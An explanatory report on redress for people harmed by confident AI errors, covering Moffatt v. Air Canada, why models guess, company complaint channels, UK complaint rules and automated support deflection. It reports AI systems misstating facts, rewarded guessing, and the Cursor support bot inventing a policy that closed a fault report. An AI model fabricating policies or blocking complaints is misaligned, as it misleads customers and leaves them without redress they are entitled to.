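# Redress for people harmed by confident AI errors

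## Confident AI errors and what redress involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes present false or unfounded statements, or findings about a person, as settled, with no sign of doubt. Such an output is a *confident error*. People who act on the error, or whom it concerns, can lose money, health, reputation or time. *Redress* is everything that a company, tribunal or other body does afterwards to put the harm right: hearing the complaint, correcting the error and compensating the person. Most of the laws and complaint procedures that apply are older than the technology.

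### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A dispute over two airline tickets in Canada went through nearly every stage of redress. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the airline's policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's reply also linked to a page with the correct rule.

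Moffatt took a screenshot of the reply. An airline employee said by telephone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). The evidence does not show that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could claim it afterwards. Moffatt then bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund on November 17.

Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not accept.

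Moffatt, without a lawyer, took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. The airline argued, among other defences, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

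The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Reasonable reliance matters most for AI errors, because a company can nearly always reply that the customer should have checked. Rivers rejected that reply because the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot. The airline also invoked its contract terms but never produced them.

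The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. Two $10 addition errors left the damages $20 below what the decision's own figures imply. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case does not establish whether a language model produced the reply, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way. Other courts have since ruled on companies' liability for AI statements, including a Munich court in a case about Google.

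### Why a wrong answer carries no warning

Language models, the systems behind most current chatbots, learn in two stages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses how each stage contributes to confident errors.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has not absorbed a particular birthday can still produce a wrong date in the same form as a right one. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on such errors by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. They showed that the error rate in producing is at least twice the error rate in sorting, apart from correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. One consequence is that if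 a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. When the researchers asked one leading model of the time for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Post-training, the second stage, could teach a model to decline such questions, but much of it encourages guessing because developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.8, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the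 chance of being right was above 50%. The people who rate answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training can reward sounding certain separately from being accurate.

AI models' failure to express doubt stems partly from how developers train and grade them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a mathematical argument that every language model will produce false outputs on some inputs. If both are right, developers can make confident errors much rarer but cannot eliminate them, and the people harmed by those errors will still need redress.

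### How often models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which consists of short factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

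| Model | Company | Rate of guessing | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October 2026 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply about 65% right and 17% wrong, so it got more questions right than Carbon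 but also gave roughly four times as many false answers.

A support chatbot that draws on a company's own documents works under quite different conditions, so these rates do not predict how often a customer will get a false answer. But the rates differ enormously among leading models, and a model with high general ability can still have a high rate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall on the firm's index in the same month that it guessed on 59%.

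### Why people act on it

AI errors do little damage unless people act on them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and were chosen because the AI system nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, where nothing was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI was available, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When participants received small payments for right answers and faced deductions for wrong ones, they consulted the AI less and were more accurate, but they still declined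 far less often than people without it.

These experiments varied whether advice was available but not its tone, so they cannot show how much a confident tone itself contributes. In a separate experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, a consistent but modest difference. Longer explanations have also raised people's confidence in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions with AI access checked facts significantly less and did worse.

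Telling every system to hedge would not solve this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared confident answers with answers that opened with phrases like "I'm not sure". People accepted the hedged answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve, which suggests that they discounted good answers along with bad. Links to sources have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's reply even though it contained a link to the correct rule. This evidence suggests that such behaviour is ordinary and that a company deploying a chatbot can expect it.

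### Three kinds of harmed people

Moffatt was a user who relied on an answer. Such users are in the best position to seek redress because they saw the output, can keep a copy, usually have some relationship with the company, and can often put a figure on the loss.

The second kind is the person an AI system makes a false statement about. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, learned from members of the public that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, Reuters reported in April 2023. Hood had alerted the authorities to the bribes and was never charged with a crime. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI threatening to sue for defamation if it did not correct the error. The error could harm Hood whether or not he had an OpenAI account. He could not know how many people had read the false statement or what wording they had seen, since ChatGPT can answer the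 same question differently each time. A refund would not repair the harm to his reputation.

Others suffer from a wrong automated decision. Between 2013 and 2015, the unemployment agency of the US state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud, and the system issued many findings that no employee had reviewed. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. By then the state had taken wages and tax refunds from many of the people affected to collect repayments and penalties. MiDAS followed programmed rules and was not a language model, but its false findings closely fit the definition of a confident error because the agency presented them as settled fact. People could lose money even if they knew the finding against them was wrong.

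Hood and the Michigan claimants were *affected non-users*, people who are not customers of an AI system but are harmed by its statements or decisions about them. A complaint procedure that begins with logging in to an account excludes such people.

### The parts of redress

Whom to approach depends on who did what. The *developer* is the company that builds an AI model. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts a system in front of people or uses it to decide about them. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Air Canada deployed its chatbot, and the tribunal did not need to ask who had built it. The distinction matters because a deployer can refund a ticket or reverse a decision at once, but often only the developer can change the underlying model, and it may never hear of the customer.

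In a *complaint*, a person tells the company that an output was wrong and caused harm, and asks it to put the matter right. Moffatt's email with the screenshot is an example.

*Correction* means something different for each of the three groups. A user needs the right answer, and later users need the chatbot to stop repeating the wrong one. Someone in Hood's position needs the false statement stopped and, where possible, corrected for those who have read it. A person wrongly accused of fraud needs the finding withdrawn and any consequences, such as a debt or a mark on a record, reversed. Air Canada's note that it could now update its chatbot was a step towards correction, but it did not address Moffatt's loss.

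*Compensation* is money, or something else of value, given for the harm. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, so it awarded the difference between the fares but nothing for the months of correspondence. The $200 coupon would have covered less than a third of that difference.

*Escalation* means passing a complaint to someone with more authority. Inside a firm, this may be a supervisor or a specialist team. Outside it, the complainant may turn to a regulator, a court or tribunal, or, in some industries, an ombudsman, an independent body that settles complaints for free. Moffatt went to a tribunal and paid $125 in fees to pursue a loss of $650.88. The decision came fifteen months after Moffatt first asked for a refund.

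## Making a complaint to an AI company or deployer

People who want redress usually have to start with the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all offer ways to report a bad answer, but most of these channels are meant for improving the product or removing unlawful content. The companies' help pages don't describe any way to ask for compensation.

### What the AI companies offer

The quickest route is the feedback button. ChatGPT users can tap the thumbs-down icon under an answer and select "Safety or Legal concern", and OpenAI staff may filter out unreliable sources that people report. Users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, can mark an answer as bad and give a reason. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, trained teams review this feedback, but people must sign in to send it and Google does not promise a reply. *Find information in faster & easier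 ways with AI Overviews* describes similar buttons for the AI-written summaries in Google's search results and does not promise a reply either. Anthropic has listed an email address for reporting erroneous answers and said it uses the reports to improve its models.

People can use a more formal route to report content that breaks the law or a company's policies. Those who submit OpenAI's *Report Content* form should receive an acknowledgement. If OpenAI then acts because the content broke its policies, it notifies the content's owner, so the person who complained may never learn the outcome. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* links to a form open to customers and the public. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from someone who often submits plainly unfounded ones.

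Google accepts legal removal requests for all its products. Google's *Report content for legal reasons* warns that the company may send a copy of each request to Lumen, a public database of takedown notices at Harvard. Lumen removes the sender's phone number, email and address, but the published notice could still repeat the false claim the sender wanted taken down.

People who are harmed by a chatbot's errors but don't use it have their best chance with a privacy request. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites people, with or without an account, to ask that inaccurate information about themselves be kept out of ChatGPT's answers. They must supply proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats where the information appeared. The links are a difficulty for someone like Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, who heard about ChatGPT's false bribery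 claim from other people and would have needed one of them to share a link.

OpenAI weighs the accuracy of the information alongside other factors, including the person's role in public life and the public interest in keeping the information available. It judges accuracy from what the person sends in, because it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". An authoritative document such as a court decision helps. But people falsely accused by a chatbot often have no such document because there was never a case, as with Hood, who was never charged.

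Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says people may have a legal right to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers, and can ask for this through its help centre or a "Report legal issue" option below the answer. Anthropic handles requests about personal data in Claude's answers in much the same way, and asks for details such as screenshots, the prompt and any web addresses in the answer. Such corrections may not last.

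Meta's route is the hardest to find. Dan Saltman of Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media posts, traced it through nine steps and three pop-ups. His *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data* says the form accepts only one kind of request, a concern that personal information appeared in an answer from Meta's AI. An earlier version offered three options, including correcting or deleting information that Meta had obtained from third parties, and did not ask for an account login, according to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*. People who want to object to Meta's training on data from third parties must give more detailed information and supporting documents, according to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority. Meta also lets people report a web source that its chatbot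 used.

| Channel | Who can use it | Reply or deadline | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini feedback (Google) | Signed-in users | None promised | No appeal described |
| Content report form (OpenAI) | Anyone; no account requirement stated | Acknowledgement only | No appeal described |
| Content report form (Anthropic) | Users and the public | None promised | No appeal described |
| Data removal request (OpenAI) | Anyone who proves their identity | One month under EU law | Data protection authority |
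| Privacy request (Anthropic) | Users and non-users | One month under EU law | Data protection authority |
| Correction request (Google) | People with rights under privacy law | One month under EU law | Data protection authority |

The one-month limit comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets companies take two more months for complex requests. OpenAI and Anthropic add no deadline of their own and describe no internal appeal. People who live where no such law applies may therefore have no deadline to rely on and no authority to turn to. Saltman points out that roughly half of US states have no comprehensive privacy law.

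Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could fill part of the gap. It requires services that host users' content to report their decisions to people who flag illegal material, and most online platforms to run an internal appeals process. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act, so these duties probably do not extend to an ordinary false answer in a private chat.

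These channels would not have been much use to Jake Moffatt, who had to complain to the deployer, Air Canada. Similarly, under an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a business that builds a service on Claude is responsible for the personal data its customers enter. How a deployer must handle complaints depends largely on its industry.

### The standard for UK financial firms

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK must follow detailed complaint rules written by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's glossary defines a complaint as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not" that alleges actual or possible financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. For most of the rules, the complaint must also be about a matter that the Financial Ombudsman Service can consider.

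A person does not have to find the right form or use the word "complaint". If AI companies adopted the same test, a comment in a feedback box saying that a wrong answer had cost someone £300 would count as a complaint, but a thumbs-down with no comment would not, because it alleges no harm.

The FCA's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require firms to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, obtaining more information where necessary. OpenAI's practice of judging disputed facts only on what the complainant supplies would not meet this standard. Firms must also explain their decisions clearly, offer redress where appropriate and promptly provide whatever the complainant accepts. The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require that complaining be free.

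The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* sets the deadlines. The firm must promptly acknowledge the complaint in writing and normally has eight weeks to send a *final response*. In that response, the firm must accept the complaint and offer redress where appropriate, offer redress without accepting the complaint, or reject it and give reasons. It must also tell the complainant about the Financial Ombudsman Service. For most complaints about payments and electronic money, the firm has 15 business days to respond, or 35 in exceptional circumstances.

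A firm that has not reached a decision after eight weeks must explain the delay, say when it expects to finish, and tell the complainant that they can go to the ombudsman without waiting. This stops a firm from blocking a complaint by never deciding it.

A response deadline alone would have done little for Moffatt at the decisive stage, because Air Canada answered the email containing the screenshot within three days. A duty to name a free ombudsman would have helped more.

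AI companies could fairly object that investigating every alleged loss in writing would be expensive, because they have far more users than a typical bank and many of those users pay nothing. The FCA's system also depends on an ombudsman to take the cases that firms fail to settle, and general-purpose chatbots have no equivalent. Even without one, an AI company could acknowledge complaints, give reasons by a fixed date and have a second member of staff review refusals. It could limit this treatment to complaints that allege real harm, as the FCA does.

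### Proving what the output was

A justified complaint can still fail if nobody can show what the system's answer was. Asking the same question again provides weak evidence, because language models usually choose each word partly at random and can answer differently the second time. Companies also replace models and change the instructions and documents that a chatbot relies on, sometimes because of the complaint itself. If Air Canada had fixed its chatbot straight after Moffatt's email, a new test would have produced the correct rule, and without the screenshot Moffatt's account would have looked mistaken.

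The company usually has a better record than the customer, but it may not keep it for long. By default, Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months, though users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. It keeps temporary chats for only 72 hours, and the same applies to chats by people who have turned off the setting that saves their activity. If Moffatt had asked about the fare in a temporary Gemini chat, Google would have deleted the record before Moffatt applied for the refund six days later.

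Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have examined them or people have attached them to feedback, but it disconnects these chats from the user's account. Google may therefore still hold the disputed answer but be unable to match it to the person complaining.

Complainants should save the whole conversation, because whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer can depend on how the question was worded. They should record the date, the time and the name of the product and model, and save a copy of any page the answer linked to, since the page may change. They should keep both a screenshot and a shared link, because OpenAI asks for links, Anthropic suggests screenshots, and a link can stop working if someone deletes the chat. People who lost money also need proof that they acted on the answer, such as a receipt showing a time after the conversation.

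To be able to reconstruct how the system produced the answer, a deployer should keep the conversation, the time, the exact model version, the deployer's own instructions to the model, and the text of any document or web page the system retrieved. These records help locate the fault. If the retrieved policy page was wrong, the deployer needs to correct it. If the page was right and the answer contradicted it, the problem lies in the model or in how the deployer set it up.

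Google already collects some of this when people report errors. According to Google, a report about an AI Overview includes the latest search query and its results. Google combines reports about Gemini in its office software with the prompts, the response, and the documents and emails that Gemini used as context.

Financial regulation could provide a benchmark for how long to keep records. The FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule* requires firms to keep a record of most complaints, and of what they did about them, for three years from receipt. But this duty begins only when the complaint arrives, and the original chat may be gone by then.

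A deployer could solve this by keeping every conversation long enough for people to discover errors, then preserving the relevant one for three years if someone complains. Moffatt sent the screenshot 86 days after the chat, so keeping chats for three months would barely have been enough. People might not discover bad tax advice for more than a year.

Storing conversations for longer increases the risk that private details about health, money or other people will be leaked, read by curious staff or obtained through legal demands. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Attaching emails to an error report can also expose people not involved in the dispute.

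A deployer could reduce this problem by offering each customer a transcript when the chat ends, so that the company does not hold the only copy. It could also keep model versions and old policy pages for years, since these need not contain personal data. After deleting a conversation, it could keep a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the exact text. If the customer later produced a transcript, the company could check it against the code.

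Companies also need to be careful about how much evidence they demand at the start. Complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service take over three weeks longer on average to reach a first assessment when important information arrives late, according to the service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). But around a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said that earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. A company could accept a short account first, secure its own logs, and then ask only for what is missing.

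The UK's rules do not yet settle what financial firms must record about their AI systems. In its response to a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reported very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that around three-quarters of firms use it. The ombudsman encouraged the FCA to make firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome, and asked for clarity on record keeping.

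### Complaints written with AI

Complainants also use AI. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated in February 2026, from a small early sample, that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the replies it receives to its initial assessments. The figure is only a rough guide, because the Service did not give the sample size or say how it recognised AI-written text. The complaints were about financial services in general, and few concerned AI errors.

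Some of the replies were clearer and better organised than they might otherwise have been. Harris (2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer, noted in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI can help people with language difficulties or neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened to them. Other submissions were long and incoherent, or cited laws and past decisions that do not exist. Caseworkers then have to check every reference, which delays other people's cases.

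The ombudsman also found that heavy use of AI made some people more entrenched in their positions and affected how often they asked for a final decision. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of an award, have sent replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. New Zealand's insurance ombudsman has seen AI tools create unrealistic expectations about disputes (Lucas, 2026, *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice*).

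People who complain about a confident AI error may thus add new errors to their own complaints. The questions companies ask can make this more likely. OpenAI's reporting form encourages people who allege illegality to name the specific law, which many could do only by consulting a lawyer or a chatbot. The form also requires them to attest that their report is accurate. Asking what happened and what harm it caused would produce more reliable information.

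Public bodies differ in how they handle complaints written with AI. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns that the London council may send back a long or unclear complaint before starting work, and that AI-assisted complaints may take longer than its published timetable. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* also prefers people's own words but promises to treat all complaints equally, however people write them. Bradford's approach is fairer to people who need help writing. A council can reasonably ask for a shorter version of any complaint, but delaying AI-assisted ones penalises people for using the tool, even if they used it well.

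The consumer organisation Which? advises people to learn their rights from a reliable source first, then give a chatbot a timeline of events and check its draft for accuracy, length and tone. The Energy Ombudsman's *Using AI to help with your energy dispute* (2026) similarly recommends using AI to support a person's own account without replacing it.

An Australian experiment built some of these safeguards into the complaint form. Researchers at the University of Newcastle tested a prototype portal that helps people write a clear, well-structured complaint. The university funded the work together with the NSW Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public services in New South Wales. The team wrote the tool's prompts specifically for complaints, to reduce the risk of invented content, and kept the tool closed so that people did not have to enter sensitive details into a public chatbot. Complainants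 controlled what they submitted.

Many participants benefited, with the largest improvements among people who speak English as a second language. In the announcement, the ombudsman gave no figures and did not say whether the clearer complaints were more likely to succeed. The portal is still a promising example for AI companies, which could offer a similar tool and fill in the date, model version and disputed answer from their logs.

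AI may eventually handle both sides of a complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service has already asked the FCA to clarify how firms should deal with disputes in which a consumer's AI agent negotiates with a firm's chatbot and no human takes part.

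## Whether automated support deflects accountability

Customers who contact a company's support desk often reach an automated system before any employee. Support teams call it *deflection* when a request ends without a member of staff handling it, whether or not the customer got a solution. Air Canada failed to persuade a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a company can still avoid responsibility in practice if its support bot ends complaints before anyone with authority sees them.

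### How support systems route and count requests

The system first identifies what the customer wants, a step called intent detection. Simple chatbots offer a menu or look for keywords. Newer ones can use a language model to sort the message into a category, such as "refund" or "login problem", and may also estimate how likely that category is to be correct. The category determines which documents the system uses and what it can do next.

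The system then sends a fixed text, writes a reply based on the company's documents, or carries out a task such as locking a bank card. It closes the request if the customer confirms that the answer helped, and may also close it if the customer stops replying. It usually hands the customer over to staff according to a rule, such as when the customer asks for a person, several answers fail, or the company reserves the topic for its employees.

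If an automated support system misclassifies a message at the start, the mistake affects every later step. Suppose a passenger writes that the airline's chatbot gave the wrong rule on bereavement fares and that this cost them $650. The system can open a case and alert an employee if it files the message under "complaint", but it will send the fare rules again if it files the message under "bereavement fares".

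The *deflection rate* is the share of contacts that end without involving staff. It is easy to calculate because the system already logs who handled each contact. The *resolution rate*, the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, is much harder to measure because a customer who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

An invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. A company receives 1,000 contacts, and 700 of them end without staff.

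| What happened | Contacts |
|---|---|
| The bot solved the problem | 420 |
| The customer came back later with the same problem | 110 |
| The customer gave up | 170 |
| Staff took over | 300 |

The deflection rate is 70%, but the bot solved only 42% of the 1,000 problems. If staff solve 80% of the 300 cases that reach them, or 240, the company solves 660 in all.

Now suppose the company hands contacts over sooner, so that 500 reach staff. Of the 200 extra contacts, the bot was failing on 195 and would have solved 5. The bot now solves 415, staff solve 400, and the total rises to 815. The deflection rate falls from 70% to 50%, so a manager who watches only that number would conclude the service had got worse.

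The rate also counts contacts rather than people. Someone who tries the bot three times and reaches an employee on the fourth attempt adds three deflections and one handover, which is a deflection rate of 75% even though that person needed staff all along.

Companies can measure resolution by asking customers a few days later whether their problem was solved, matching repeat contacts across chat, email and telephone, or checking whether a promised refund was paid. Counting only repeat contacts would miss the 170 people who gave up, because they never come back. The strongest test would be to send a random share of customers straight to staff and compare how many problems each group still had a month later.

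### How a bot can block a complaint

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, collects complaints about banks, lenders and debt collectors. Its *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) uses them to describe how automated support fails. By 2023, the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and about 98 million people dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

Some customers got stuck in what the CFPB calls "doom loops", repeated unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. One person received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe. The collector's telephone system asked for account details, and its chatbot kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Many affected non-users also have no account. Another person could not get past a virtual assistant on the day a credit card payment was due, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record.

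A bot can also fail to recognise a complaint. The CFPB warned that some chatbots start the process for disputing a transaction only if the customer uses particular words, which is especially hard on people with limited English. Under the UK rules for financial firms, a message that alleges a loss can start the eight-week deadline, so if the bot closes the conversation without logging it, the deadline may be running without anyone at the firm knowing.

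Even if a support bot detects that a customer is disputing a record, it may have only that record to check, so it cannot determine whether the record is right. One consumer tried for two weeks to reach a person at a company that held their credit report. A mortgage lender could not obtain the report because it appeared to be frozen, but the company's automated system kept confirming that it was not.

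A bot can pay or correct only what the company allows it to. Without access to the refund system, it cannot give a refund, even if it interprets the request correctly. The CFPB suggested that companies may choose automation partly to protect revenue, because automated systems may be less likely to waive fees or negotiate. Its evidence for this is weak because the supporting footnote cites a news investigation into software that sets apartment rents, not customer support.

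The CFPB gave reasons to doubt that customers will punish companies with poor support by leaving. People usually discover how good a firm's support is only after signing up, when switching takes effort, and they do not choose their credit reporting company or, often, the company that services their mortgage.

### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, a code editor with AI features made by Anysphere, told customers about a company policy that did not exist. Users were being logged out when they switched between computers, and some asked support why. The bot replied in an email signed "Sam" that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reported. According to eWeek, the bot also wrote that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

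Sam was an AI system, and customers were free to use several machines. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and attributed the logouts to a session-management bug, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. CX Network reported that the correction came three hours later, after angry users had spread the story and many had threatened to cancel.

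Cursor's bot invented a policy, whereas Air Canada's chatbot misstated an existing one. The invented policy made a report of a fault look like a policy question that had been answered. Someone skimming the exchange would have seen no reason to alert an engineer, and a company that counted only closed requests could have recorded the email as a success.

Users exposed the error by comparing their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News. That worked quickly because Cursor's customers are mostly software developers who use the same forums. A bank customer who receives a false rule about their own account may never find anyone else who got the same answer.

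### The case for automated support

A chatbot can answer thousands of people at once, at any hour, and for many requests that is all the customer needs. According to the CFPB, bank chatbots in 2023 already handled tasks such as checking a balance, paying a bill and locking a lost card. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had passed a billion interactions with nearly 32 million customers by October 2022. Sending every balance check to an employee would make people with disputes wait longer.

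Automation is also cheaper. The CFPB cited savings of $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per interaction, but this comes from a 2017 forecast of savings by 2022, so it reflects what the industry expected rather than what it achieved. If the forecast is accurate, deflecting 700 contacts instead of 500 in the invented example above would save another $140 and leave 155 more problems unsolved, a saving of about 90 cents per additional unsolved problem.

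A well-maintained bot should give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question, whereas employees vary in training and patience. But a mistake in the bot's instructions or documents can reach every customer.

Some people would also rather not speak to staff, perhaps because they are embarrassed about a debt, have difficulty hearing, or write a language better than they speak it. Written support also helps with accountability because it leaves a record. Jake Moffatt's screenshot settled what Air Canada's chatbot had written, but the evidence did not make clear what an employee had said by phone about later refunds.

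Human agents are not always better. A company's chat service promised one customer, who later complained to the CFPB, that it would open a dispute and credit their account within 48 hours, but nobody opened the dispute. A later chat agent confirmed this and made the same promise, again without a case number, and the customer was soon talking to a third agent. It is unclear from the complaint which of these agents were human. The CFPB put highly scripted employees in the same category as chatbots because both may be unable to depart from the script.

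### What the evidence can support

Complaints to the CFPB show that these failures happen and how, but not how often, because people whose problems were solved have no reason to complain to a regulator. The CFPB did not count how many complaints involved chatbots or compare them with complaints about human support. The complaints it quoted date from June 2020 to January 2023, when much of the industry still used simple rule-based chatbots.

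Current language models can usually recognise a dispute however the customer words it, so the keyword problem should be much smaller now. But a fluent system can create a different problem by inventing a reason to close the request, as the Cursor bot did. Better models also do not by themselves solve the problem of authority, which depends on the permissions a company gives its bot.

The CFPB also cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated, and 78% needed a person after the chatbot failed. If the second figure were typical, chatbots would solve at most 22% of requests, far fewer than in the invented example. That is hard to believe for routine tasks such as checking a balance. The CFPB took the figures from a *Forbes* article about the holiday shopping season and didn't give the sample size or question wording. The figures are evidence that many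 people have had bad experiences with chatbots, but weaker evidence of how often chatbots fail.

More recent evidence from the UK is ambiguous. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received very few complaints about firms' AI, perhaps because the systems work well or because firms use them mainly for internal tasks. But customers may also not know that AI was involved, or may give up before reaching the ombudsman. The low number is reassuring only if dissatisfied people can complain, which is uncertain.

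The ombudsman warned that automated triage, the software that decides which cases staff see first, could filter out vulnerable customers with complex or unusual circumstances if it is rigid or opaque. The ombudsman encouraged the regulator to make firms show that their triage actively identifies these customers, and to reinforce customers' ability to ask for human review and a plain explanation.

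Customers had to contact support repeatedly even before AI. The preamble to Spain's new customer service law (official gazette, BOE, 2025) notes that many consumer complaints involve repeated calls to customer service, but it gives no rate and does not separate automated from human support.

None of these sources reports how many automated contacts solve the customer's problem, how many people return, or how many give up. Without those numbers, a company's deflection rate is no evidence that it is helping its customers. A company that wants credit for automated support could publish its resolution rate next to its deflection rate and explain how it measured resolution.

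### Rights to reach a person

Some governments have legislated without waiting for better data. Spain's Law 10/2025 has unusually detailed rules (BOE, 2025). It covers companies of any size in utilities, passenger transport, postal services, telecoms and finance. In other sectors, it applies to consumer businesses with at least 250 employees, annual revenue above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million.

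Companies may not use answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. A customer dealing with a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. The employee must answer in real time and identify themselves. Companies must meet 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A customer who is dissatisfied with the employee can ask for a supervisor or a quality department. The supervisor or department must take over during the same conversation or, if that takes three minutes or more, call back the same working day.

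The law also makes it harder for a company to lose track of a complaint. Any statement that a product or service was defective counts as a complaint, whatever the company calls it internally. The company must give each complaint a tracking code and, on request, a receipt with its content, date and time. It normally has 15 working days to resolve the matter. It must respond to every point, may not refuse with a generic reply, and may not close a case simply because the deadline has passed. In a dispute over whether it followed these rules, the company has to prove that it did.

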